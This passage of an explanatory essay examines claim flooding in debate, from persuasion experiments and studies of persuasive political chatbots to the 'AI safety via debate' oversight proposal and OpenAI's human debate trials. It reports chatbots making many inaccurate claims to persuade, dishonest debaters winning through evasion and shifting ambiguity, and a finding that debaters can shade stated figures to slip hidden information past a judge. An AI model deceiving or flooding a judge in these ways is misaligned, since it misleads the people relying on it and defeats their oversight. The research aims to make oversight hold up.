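Supporters say speed lets students test more ideas. *Spreading*, a lesson from a high school debate curriculum, says speaking fast allows more arguments and more in-depth debates, as long as the speaker stays clear. Eisenstadt (2021) summarises another common defence, that spreading teaches students to pick the best counterattack, weigh outcomes and make tactical concessions. Sounding Out! compares the research a team collects on a year's topic to a master's thesis.

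Policy debaters also have protections that Gish's opponents lacked. They know the resolution for months, and the organizers of the college championship ask teams to post outlines of their past cases online, so opponents can prepare answers. Debaters must cite their evidence in full, and a team can challenge a misquotation. All this makes refutation easier. But we can't learn from tournaments whether the truth usually wins under these conditions, because students argue whichever side they are given and the judge doesn't try to establish which side is correct.

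The objection that spreading shuts people out is harder to answer. Corbit cites one account that by the mid-1970s, speed and jargon had made college rounds inaccessible to anyone who wasn't a debater. Another account he cites says that some former judges refused to let their teams compete. The protections also work best for people already involved in debate. A well-coached team has prepared answers and knows which arguments to group or concede, while a newcomer facing fifteen arguments instead of the usual five or six may have answers to only a few.

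## Do more claims persuade? Experiments with readers and with political chatbots

Judges at debate tournaments credit unanswered arguments by convention. Ordinary readers don't follow this convention, and a long list of claims might impress them or make them suspicious. Psychologists have been testing which of these happens since at least 1980.

### Three arguments or nine

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published the best-known experiment in 1984. Students read an editorial in favour of introducing comprehensive exams at their university. It gave either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak. Some students read that the exams would start the next year, and others that they would start in ten years, after they had left. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) gives an example of each kind. A strong argument was that the national accrediting board would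 give the university its top rating if it introduced the exams. A weak one compared testing graduate students but not undergraduates to racial discrimination.

When the exams were ten years away, nine arguments persuaded students more than three did, whether the arguments were strong or weak, according to a summary from the Rotman School of Management. Nine weak arguments were even more persuasive than three strong ones. But students who expected to sit the exams found three strong arguments more convincing than nine weak ones. Adding strong arguments made these students more likely to be persuaded, while adding weak ones made them less likely to be.

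*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains results like these by describing two routes to persuasion. People on the central route think through the arguments, while those on the peripheral route rely on a cue that takes little thought, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (1985), Wood, Kallgren and Priesler point out that readers often have to assess an argument carefully to notice that it is bad. Having a stake in the issue gives people a reason to make that effort, but Petty and Cacioppo add that even highly motivated people may rely on cues if they lack the ability to assess the arguments. A judge in an AI debate could easily lack that ability.

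In a mock trial that the Rotman School of Management also describes, the prosecution and the defence each gave one, four or seven arguments, and participants then rated how guilty the defendant was. More arguments from either side moved the ratings in that side's favour.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that people who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. They responded to the number of arguments even though they had a stake, perhaps because the longer message gave them more good reasons. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later attempt to give students a real stake by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments turned out to be of middling quality, and neither the stake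 nor the number of arguments had a significant effect by itself.

### When weak arguments dilute strong ones

Each of the 1984 editorials used only strong arguments or only weak ones, whereas a speaker who makes every available argument usually mixes the two. The US National Institutes of Health once published ten reasons to quit smoking, ranging from a lower risk of heart attack to better-smelling clothes. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either the whole list or only its two strongest reasons. On a seven-point scale, the smokers' inclination to quit averaged 3.90 after ten reasons and 5.36 after two. When another 34 people were asked to choose one of the lists for a campaign, 88% chose the longer one.

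Students who read ten reasons to vote were likewise less inclined to vote than students who read only the best three (5.54 versus 6.25). In a third experiment, on exercise, the short list worked better only for people who enjoy thinking things through. The long list worked slightly better for the others, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

These experiments were small, and the effect doesn't always appear. *When Less is More*, a preprint that tested it on subjects including legal reasoning and AI regulation, reports some dilution in its first study, which its second study did not replicate.

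Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, suggest a reason for such mixed results. In their first experiment, German participants read a politician's case for renovating a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut pollution. Adding three minor arguments, about a window, some lighting and broken tiles, raised support from 3.88 to 4.22 on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the strong argument for a railway project was that it would save passengers half an hour. Adding that the ride would be quieter, less curvy and less bumpy lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47. Obermaier and Koch suspected that the size of the gap between strong and weak arguments mattered, because participants had perceived a wider gap in strength for the railway than for the cultural centre.

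They tested this with an advertisement for an annual health check. Average support was 3.56 when the advertisement gave only one strong argument, early detection of heart disease. Adding three moderate arguments, such as dietary advice, raised support to 4.07, while adding three weak ones, such as a free video about cholesterol, lowered it to 3.11.

### Adding and averaging

Suppose a reader gives a strong argument 8 points and each of three weak ones 2 points. If the reader adds the points, the score is 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14, so the weak arguments help. If the reader averages them, the score is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, and the speaker would have done better to make only the strong argument. Now suppose a flooder makes thirty claims worth 2 points each and an opponent makes five worth 8 points each. The flooder wins by 60 to 40 if the reader adds, but loses by 8 to 2 if the reader averages.

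Neither rule fits the health-check results. Adding can't explain why feeble arguments did harm. Averaging can't explain why moderate ones helped, because three arguments worth 5 points each would pull the average down from 8 to 5.75. A third rule does better. It includes the reader's starting opinion in the average, here as two extra items worth 0 points each:

| Rule | Strong argument alone | With three weak ones | With three moderate ones |
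|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| Simple averaging | 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 |
| Averaging with a starting opinion | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Measured support for the health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Only the third rule puts the three advertisements in the right order. The points are invented, so this only illustrates the rule. The rule can also reproduce the 1984 result, if we assume that students with nothing at stake didn't distinguish good arguments from bad. If they gave every argument 5 points, three arguments would score 3 (15 ÷ 5) and nine would score 4.1 (45 ÷ 11).

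People therefore roughly add up arguments when the extra ones seem at least moderately good, or when they don't look closely enough to tell. They come closer to averaging when some arguments seem clearly weak beside the best one. Low stakes alone don't ensure that more arguments persuade better than fewer. Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose topics that meant little to their readers, and three weak arguments alone still did worse than a single strong one in both experiments that compared them.

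But weak arguments in these experiments, such as a free video as a reason to have a medical check, were easy to recognise. A false claim can sound strong, as Gish's claim about a river climbing over a plateau did, and averaging then doesn't protect the reader.

### Chatbots that argue with facts

Much larger experiments on political chatbots have since measured how many claims a persuader makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the strongest of early 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive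 conversation.

Each model received one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could shifted opinion by 8.34 points compared with the control group, while those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.60 points. Models told to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than those told only to persuade.

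The researchers then used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable factual claim in more than 91,000 conversations, and found 466,769. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all combinations of model, training and instruction, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. For models that had gone through their developers' own training, the estimate is 75%.

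Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. That instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

The most persuasive combinations shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They produced 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one. Fan and colleagues found that paid online workers took 8.8 minutes to check a claim. At that rate, checking 22 claims would take more than three hours.

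The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

### What the researchers randomised

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the models, training methods and instructions at random, so we can conclude that the instruction to use facts caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. They didn't assign the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra claims caused the persuasion. Telling a model to use facts may also make its messages longer or make it sound more expert, and either could persuade people. The figures of 44% and 75% describe how well the number of claims predicts persuasion, not how much persuasion would be lost without the claims.

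One of the study's results suggests that persuasion depended on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would shift opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain.

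A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), directly tested a limit on volume. It compared how well AI and elite competitive debaters changed people's opinions by text chat. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent each reply in under a second. In one condition, the researchers made it reply at about the debaters' length and speed, with 55 words per reply and a 92-second delay. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which eliminated the AI's advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

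Participants were randomly matched with the limited or the unlimited AI, so the limit itself caused the drop in persuasion. But it reduced words, speed and claims together. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 data, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were, which suggests that the cut in claims mattered more than the cut in words. It is harder to explain by claims alone why the limited AI was no more persuasive than the debaters, since it made more than twice as many claims. Training had raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which puts it between four and five per conversation.

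Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

The number of claims could matter for several reasons. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number itself as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo proposed. If that were the main reason, their theory would predict that the AI's effect fades faster than the humans'. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI had kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders had kept 5% of theirs. Both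 figures are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the AI's effect faded faster.

In both studies, participants could object to the chatbot's claims, but nobody of equal skill argued the other side or pointed out errors. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive many claims are to someone who hears one side, not who would win a debate. An opponent who could show that six of 22 claims were false might turn the long list into a disadvantage.

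### Machine fact-checking

Making claims takes almost no effort when an AI can produce 37 of them in a short chat. The 2025 study shows that AI has also made checking much faster. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked all 466,769 claims in under seven weeks. At 8.8 minutes per claim, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 34 years.

To test the machine's ratings, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 of the messages. The correlation between the human and machine accuracy scores was 0.84, which is good enough for comparing the average accuracy of two models. It is weaker evidence that the machine rates individual claims correctly, because the scores compared were averages for whole messages. The researchers had also picked messages that ranged evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, and a high correlation is easier to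 get on a sample like that than on one where most messages are mostly right.

Prices from 2026 also show that human checking costs far more than machine checking. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 per claim for people to check statements in AI answers from scratch. The AI agent that Huang and colleagues used cost less than 18 cents for a whole article, and nearly two-thirds of that went on web searches. The two projects checked different material, so this comparison is only rough.

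Some kinds of claim cost even less to check. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for false citations and found that simple rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per citation, while a query to a language model cost a few cents. A tool like this might have saved Saladin's librarians from searching for the journal Gish misnamed, but it wouldn't have shown that Gish had misused the quotation.

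Machine checkers still make mistakes. In *CommunityFact* (2026), three models with web search judged claims from Community Notes, the corrections that users of X add to posts. They scored about 76 to 84 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance over the possible verdicts. The strongest models of late 2026, which were not tested, may do better. Finding the right evidence seems to be much of the difficulty. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models with web search still struggled to verify political claims unless someone gave them selected background material. People also agree more easily once they have the evidence. When two extra annotators received the passages behind 50 of the $7.50 verdicts, all three sets of factual labels matched for 94% of the claims.

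If one false claim is enough to lose a debate, even a small error rate in checking claims matters. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. An honest debater who makes 30 true claims would then have a 79% chance of having at least one rejected and losing the debate. To prevent this, someone would have to review each rejection before it counted.

A debater who reaches a correct verdict also has to convince the judge. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a competition for fact-checking systems, reports that AI-written fact-checks had been much worse than experts' articles, especially at building a coherent argument for why a claim was true or false. An honest debater might learn within seconds that a claim is false but still need a minute of the debate to show it.

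Cheaper checking doesn't remove the asymmetry if making claims gets cheaper too. At Huang and colleagues' average ratio of 12.4 to 1 between the cost of checking and the cost of writing, a checker with the same budget as the writer would still leave about 92% of the articles unchecked. The lower price helps much more when a rule limits the number of claims. Checking 30 claims would cost $225 at the human price, but less than $6 at 18 cents each. These savings apply only to claims that a web search can settle, and AI debate is meant partly for questions that a search can't settle.

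## The AI debate proposal and the proof that a judge can check one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for a human judge to reach the right verdict after hearing a tiny part of everything that could be said. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues accepted that only experiments could show where lying is harder than refuting a lie.

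Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before instead of adding to a list of beaches, temperatures and prices, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose. The debate therefore follows a single branch of a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters always make their strongest move, the end of that branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence about which of them is better.

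These rules should also resist flooding. Unlike in American competitive debating, a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are, so each false claim a debater adds gives the other side another chance to win. Irving and colleagues thought judges might find this rule unintuitive. Even after the opponent shows that one of a debater's points is misleading, the judge may still believe a stronger, more emotionally convincing one. The researchers suggested instructing judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the exposure doesn't settle the original question.

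### Finding a lie by halving

One of their examples is a debate about how many primes lie below a large number. For 1,048,576 (2^20), the right answer is 82,025, but the proposer claims 82,026. The proposer must also state how many of these primes are in the lower half of the range. If it gives the true figure, 43,390, its total implies 38,636 in the upper half, which is one too many. The critic picks the upper half, the proposer splits that in two, and so on. After 20 choices, a single number is left, and the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

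Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a fast judge can get the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. A computer can answer these questions with a reasonable amount of memory, but it may need an astronomical amount of time. With only one debater, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this class is much smaller.

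### Digits from four or six pixels

The first experiment used handwritten digits and no language. Two AI players saw an image of a digit, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. The honest player named the right digit and the dishonest player named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke, up to a total of four or six, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely. Players couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

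In a harder version, the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit, and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The figures show how often the judge was right. The middle version was still demanding because the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies, although it could choose different pixels against each. Cutting the limit from six pixels to four lowered the judge's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points when the rules tied the liar to one named digit, and by 14.7 points when they didn't. Going second raised the honest player's win rate by about three points, and by 14 to 17 points in the harder version.

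The experiment provides little evidence about flooding, since both players had the same number of pixels, every pixel was true, and neither player could explain or rebut anything. An informal game that Irving and colleagues put on a website is more relevant. Two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one of them says that a certain pixel is green because it belongs to the cat's eye, the other can reveal the pixel and win if it isn't green. A player who doesn't reveal it in effect admits that it is green. One check can therefore deter any number of false claims about pixels. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they didn't report a formal trial.

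### When honesty takes too many steps

In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to know which half contains the lie. Below 2^20, a laptop can count the primes in a moment. For numbers of up to 300 digits, the debate would still take only about 1,000 rounds, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10^150 steps. The proof assumes that the honest debater can do this anyway. A dishonest debater can make up a number without counting, so with realistic computing power, this is an extreme case of refutation cost asymmetry.

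*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption for a narrower set of questions. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than answering the question once would take, and the judge does far less. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

In the single-step challenge, both sides start from an agreed procedure that answers the question in *T* steps. The proposer writes out the result of every step. The critic runs the procedure too and names a step that the proposer got wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest proposer, because the procedure still requires it to write exactly *T* results. If its final answer is wrong, at least one of those results must be wrong, and the critic can find one by running the procedure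 once.

The critic can safely challenge the first entry that differs from its own, but a later entry may follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Suppose the procedure is to add 17 and 25, triple the result and subtract 9. The correct entries are 42, 126 and 117, and the proposer writes 43, 129 and 120. All three are wrong, but if the critic challenged the second, the judge would see that three times 43 is 129 and rule for the proposer.

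The method gains this efficiency by narrowing its scope to questions whose answers a very patient person could verify by reading the whole record. The record therefore has to be short enough for such a person to read, which rules out the 300-digit prime count unless someone finds a much faster way to do it.

Steps can include human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, in which one step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. People will disagree about some studies, so the proposer states what share of people would call a given study flawed, say three-quarters. If the critic disputes that figure, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

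Small errors in many such steps could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The proof therefore requires that if every stated share is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the procedure's final answer shifts by at most *K* points. The number of ratings the judge needs then grows with *K* squared but not with the length of the record. With the constants in the proof and *K* = 1, settling one disputed step would still take about 20 million ratings, though a tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

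The tolerance also gives debaters some freedom that the judge may not want them to have. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can shade its stated shares slightly in a chosen direction and still win. Over many steps, the shading can convey information unrelated to the question.

### A judge who reads 23 bits

The 2023 proof put a limit on how much work the honest debater must do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (*Debate is efficient with your time*, February 2026) asked how little the judge needs to read. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of the right verdict, provided the honest side plays well.

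They broke the computation into very simple steps, called gates, each of which takes two bits and gives one. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose the proposer argues that the answer is no, which means that the last gate gives 0. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes down the output of every gate.
2. The critic accepts the record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the record ends in 1, the critic can just point to the last gate.
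3. The judge reads which gate the critic named, then reads the proposer's output for that gate and its two inputs. If the proposer wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, the critic wins. If the output is right, the proposer wins, unless the critic has pointed to a final 1.

Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, because each additional bit doubles the number of gates that the critic can tell apart. The judge then reads three more bits, so the total is at most

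log₂(size) + 3,

where size is the number of gates. For a computation of 1,048,576 steps, log₂(size) is 20 and the judge reads 23 bits. Only three of these come from the million or so that the proposer wrote. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit, and a computation of about a billion steps needs 33.

A flooder can hardly exhaust this judge, but the opponent still has to go through all 1,048,576 steps. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open how far the result holds for debaters with limited power.

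The number of bits a judge reads also limits how many rounds of the debate the judge can use. A judge who reads three bits starts at one fixed place. The bit there determines which of two places the judge reads next, and the two bits together determine which of four places the judge reads last. Across all possible debates, the judge could look at only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 places. In general, a judge who reads *l* bits has fewer than 2^*l* places to look. This is also why the judge can't read far fewer bits than the bound allows. If the answer depends on every one of *n* bits in the question, all *n* must be among those places, so *l* has to be at least log₂(*n*).

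Debaters can skip any round in which neither side writes anything where the judge might look. Such a round could affect the verdict only through later statements that depend on it, and an honest debater whose strategy beats every possible reply can imagine any reply to the skipped round and carry on as if the opponent had given it. By removing all such rounds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge who reads *l* bits never needs more than 2^*l* rounds. A round here is one bit from each side, which is much less than a speech. The limit is 32 rounds for a judge who reads five bits. It rises to about 8.4 million for one who reads 23, which hardly restricts anyone in practice.

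The single-step challenge also works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would read a long debate and apply a known procedure to reach a verdict, the proposer can write out the steps of that procedure and the critic can challenge one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that a judge can decide every question that efficient debate can decide while reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. But debaters can't write out a person's reasoning step by step. The 2026 paper lists judges with opaque workings, including large language models, as an open problem.

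### Can the critic find the false step?

With an agreed procedure, a judge can find an error by running the procedure and comparing results. Most arguments have no such procedure. Even in mathematics, where the standard of proof is clear, AI critics miss many errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate or doctoral level that experts had already marked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, rejecting invalid proofs for a sound reason 55.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for GPT-5.5 and 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark left out proofs that were trivial to judge, so these rates are for fairly difficult cases.

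Models do better on school-level competition problems, and better still with a proof checker. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to name the first wrong step in a proof or say there was none. By itself, it was right on 72% of 350 olympiad problems, and with help from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, it was right on 81%. Stronger models have appeared since, and Lean rejects any false step in a proof written entirely in its language. But the models that wrote these proofs made their mistakes by accident, while a dishonest proposer would try to put the error where the critic is least likely to look. Some arguments may even contain errors that neither side can find, which became the main worry after OpenAI's trials with human debaters.

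### Can the judge check it?

Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic says the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1,729. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference, which the judge may be able to check even though it contains terms they don't understand. Someone who doesn't know what a left adjoint is can still see that if left adjoints are unique, and this object is a left adjoint, then this object is unique. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

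Checking a step in an ordinary argument takes judgement, unlike checking an AND gate, so a person will sometimes get it wrong, and the opponent chooses which step the person sees. Suppose an honest proposer writes 1,000 correct steps and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of them. A dishonest critic can win by challenging any of those ten or so steps, if it can tell which they are. A judge who is right about 99% of steps could then be wrong about almost every debate of this length. Asking several judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to a judge who answers some questions wrongly.

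### Cases that survive a false step

Even in a proof, one false step may not be fatal. The experts who marked the proofs for Kong and colleagues separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation, because the first mistake in a proof was often not the one that invalidated it. A strict single-step challenge would reject a sound proof because of such a slip.

The problem is worse for arguments that don't form a chain. Suppose a museum has six reasons to think a painting is by a certain artist: the pigments, the canvas, the underdrawing, a letter, a bill of sale and a diary entry. Before seeing any of them, a curator thinks the odds are even, and each reason triples the odds. If the reasons are independent, together they raise the odds to 729 to 1, or 99.9%. If the letter turns out to be forged, the other five still give odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6%. If one dealer forged the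 letter, the bill and the diary entry, the other three give 27 to 1, or about 96%. Under the single-step challenge, the museum loses in either case, although the painting is almost certainly genuine.

Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it. This protects honest but uncertain evidence, but the judge still has to decide how much of the museum's case remains once the letter is refuted, and flooding can work again at that point.

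Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a judge of this kind in a mathematical model. Each debater reveals one true fact per turn, and after a fixed number of turns the judge works out the most probable answer. A dishonest debater can still mislead the judge by revealing a true fact that seems to refute the right answer, until the honest debater reveals another that explains it away. In the worst cases, explaining away each such fact takes several turns, and the debate ends before the honest debater can finish.

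The model gives better results when the facts are independent evidence. Each side's best strategy is to use its strongest facts, and the judge's error depends only on the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. A short limit therefore favours a side with a few strong facts over one with many weak ones. This helps against a flooder with little real evidence, but it misleads the judge when the weak facts together outweigh the strong ones.

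Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a rule that allows for some false steps without making the critic answer everything. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who doesn't know where the errors are can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding one. Ten such picks would find at least one error about 95% of the time. The proposer wouldn't gain by listing 9,900 papers instead of 99 if it still said that two-thirds of them were sound and supported the claim.

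If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false paper among those 50 overturns the claim, and a random pick may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the rule, the critic can object that the case is too sensitive to a single error, and the proposer then loses. A long chain of reasoning is even more sensitive. If one of 1,048,576 steps is wrong, a random pick would find it about once in a million tries, so the critic has to know which step to check.

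An honest proposer can't use the rule to defend a true claim that depends on 50 papers out of 99. If checking a paper requires another debate of the same kind, the guaranteed chance of catching the lie falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16, and after five levels it is 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues proved that no rule can do substantially better if it uses only people's judgements, without inspecting how they reach them.

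## OpenAI's human trials and the arguments nobody could refute

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried out debate with people in place of AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same amount.

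The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They aimed this high because, in theory, honesty should have a systematic advantage rather than a slight edge. They ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest debater could win, changed the rules and tried again. They did much of this among themselves, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. They published no tally of wins, so the trials are evidence of which tactics can work but not of how often they do.

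### How dishonest debaters won in free text

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in up to 350 characters. Crowd workers judged the transcripts but tended to rush. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Evasion was the main reason. In a debate about an iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze with uneven density. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked one of their own. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had addressed. Both debaters ended up repeating their most convincing points instead of narrowing the disagreement.

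Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked this account seemed to do worse than one who gave their own.

Very little of this was claim flooding. Both sides had the same limit of 350 characters, or about 60 words, which left room for only a few claims. The closest thing to flooding was the judges' trouble keeping track of objections, but a cap on claims wouldn't have solved it, because dodging a question takes only one sentence. Scott had the same problem in formal debates with Gish, where she couldn't stop him and insist on an answer.

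### Lists of claims and one dispute at a time

The team's first remedy was to make debaters list their claims. Both debaters write at the same time, and each supports their position with two to four subclaims, using at most 250 characters for the whole argument. Each then writes objections to the other's list, again in 250 characters. The other debater can challenge an objection or concede it, which adds it to their own argument.

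The researchers next had debates follow one disputed claim at a time. A challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, in which both sides list subclaims again. The debate ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if nothing remains in dispute. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate. The judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so anyone who clearly lies loses. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to follow.

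Under these rules, a debater gains very little from flooding, since nobody can list more than four claims and the verdict depends on one dispute. But repetition became a problem. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano explain that if both sides sometimes choose where the debate goes next, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can settle. Of the failures they list, this one depends most clearly on quantity, though of turns rather than claims.

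Their solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose the next dispute. Barnes explained the reasoning to Filan in a 2021 podcast interview. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can take several deductions to reach it, then make up the lost points by winning. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find.

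### Cross-examination

Short claims made ambiguity worse. The dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but the water spills only if the total displacement increases, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater could say they meant the ice alone when the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, then switch to the ice and air together when the honest debater challenged the spill.

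Pointing out that a debater has switched the meaning of a phrase takes more words than making the switch, so a single ambiguous phrase can make a false argument harder to refute than to make, even without a flood of claims. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch to the judge sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge can't simply rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

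Their answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only if a debater quotes it. A debater can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any contradiction.

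Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. After one round, the dispute has narrowed to the claim that there are five primes up to 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The dishonest debater supports the claim of five with two subclaims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.

If "between" includes 5, the second subclaim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7. The honest debater asks a saved copy of that debater which meaning it intended. In the worked example, the copy says that the range starts above 5, so the honest debater challenges the second subclaim, and the judge only has to look for primes among the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had said that the range includes 5, the honest debater would have challenged the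 addition instead.

This suits AI systems better than people because developers can copy AI systems. For human debaters, the team proposed bringing in a partner who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. It also proposed returning to that statement and replaying the debate whenever an answer was surprising.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

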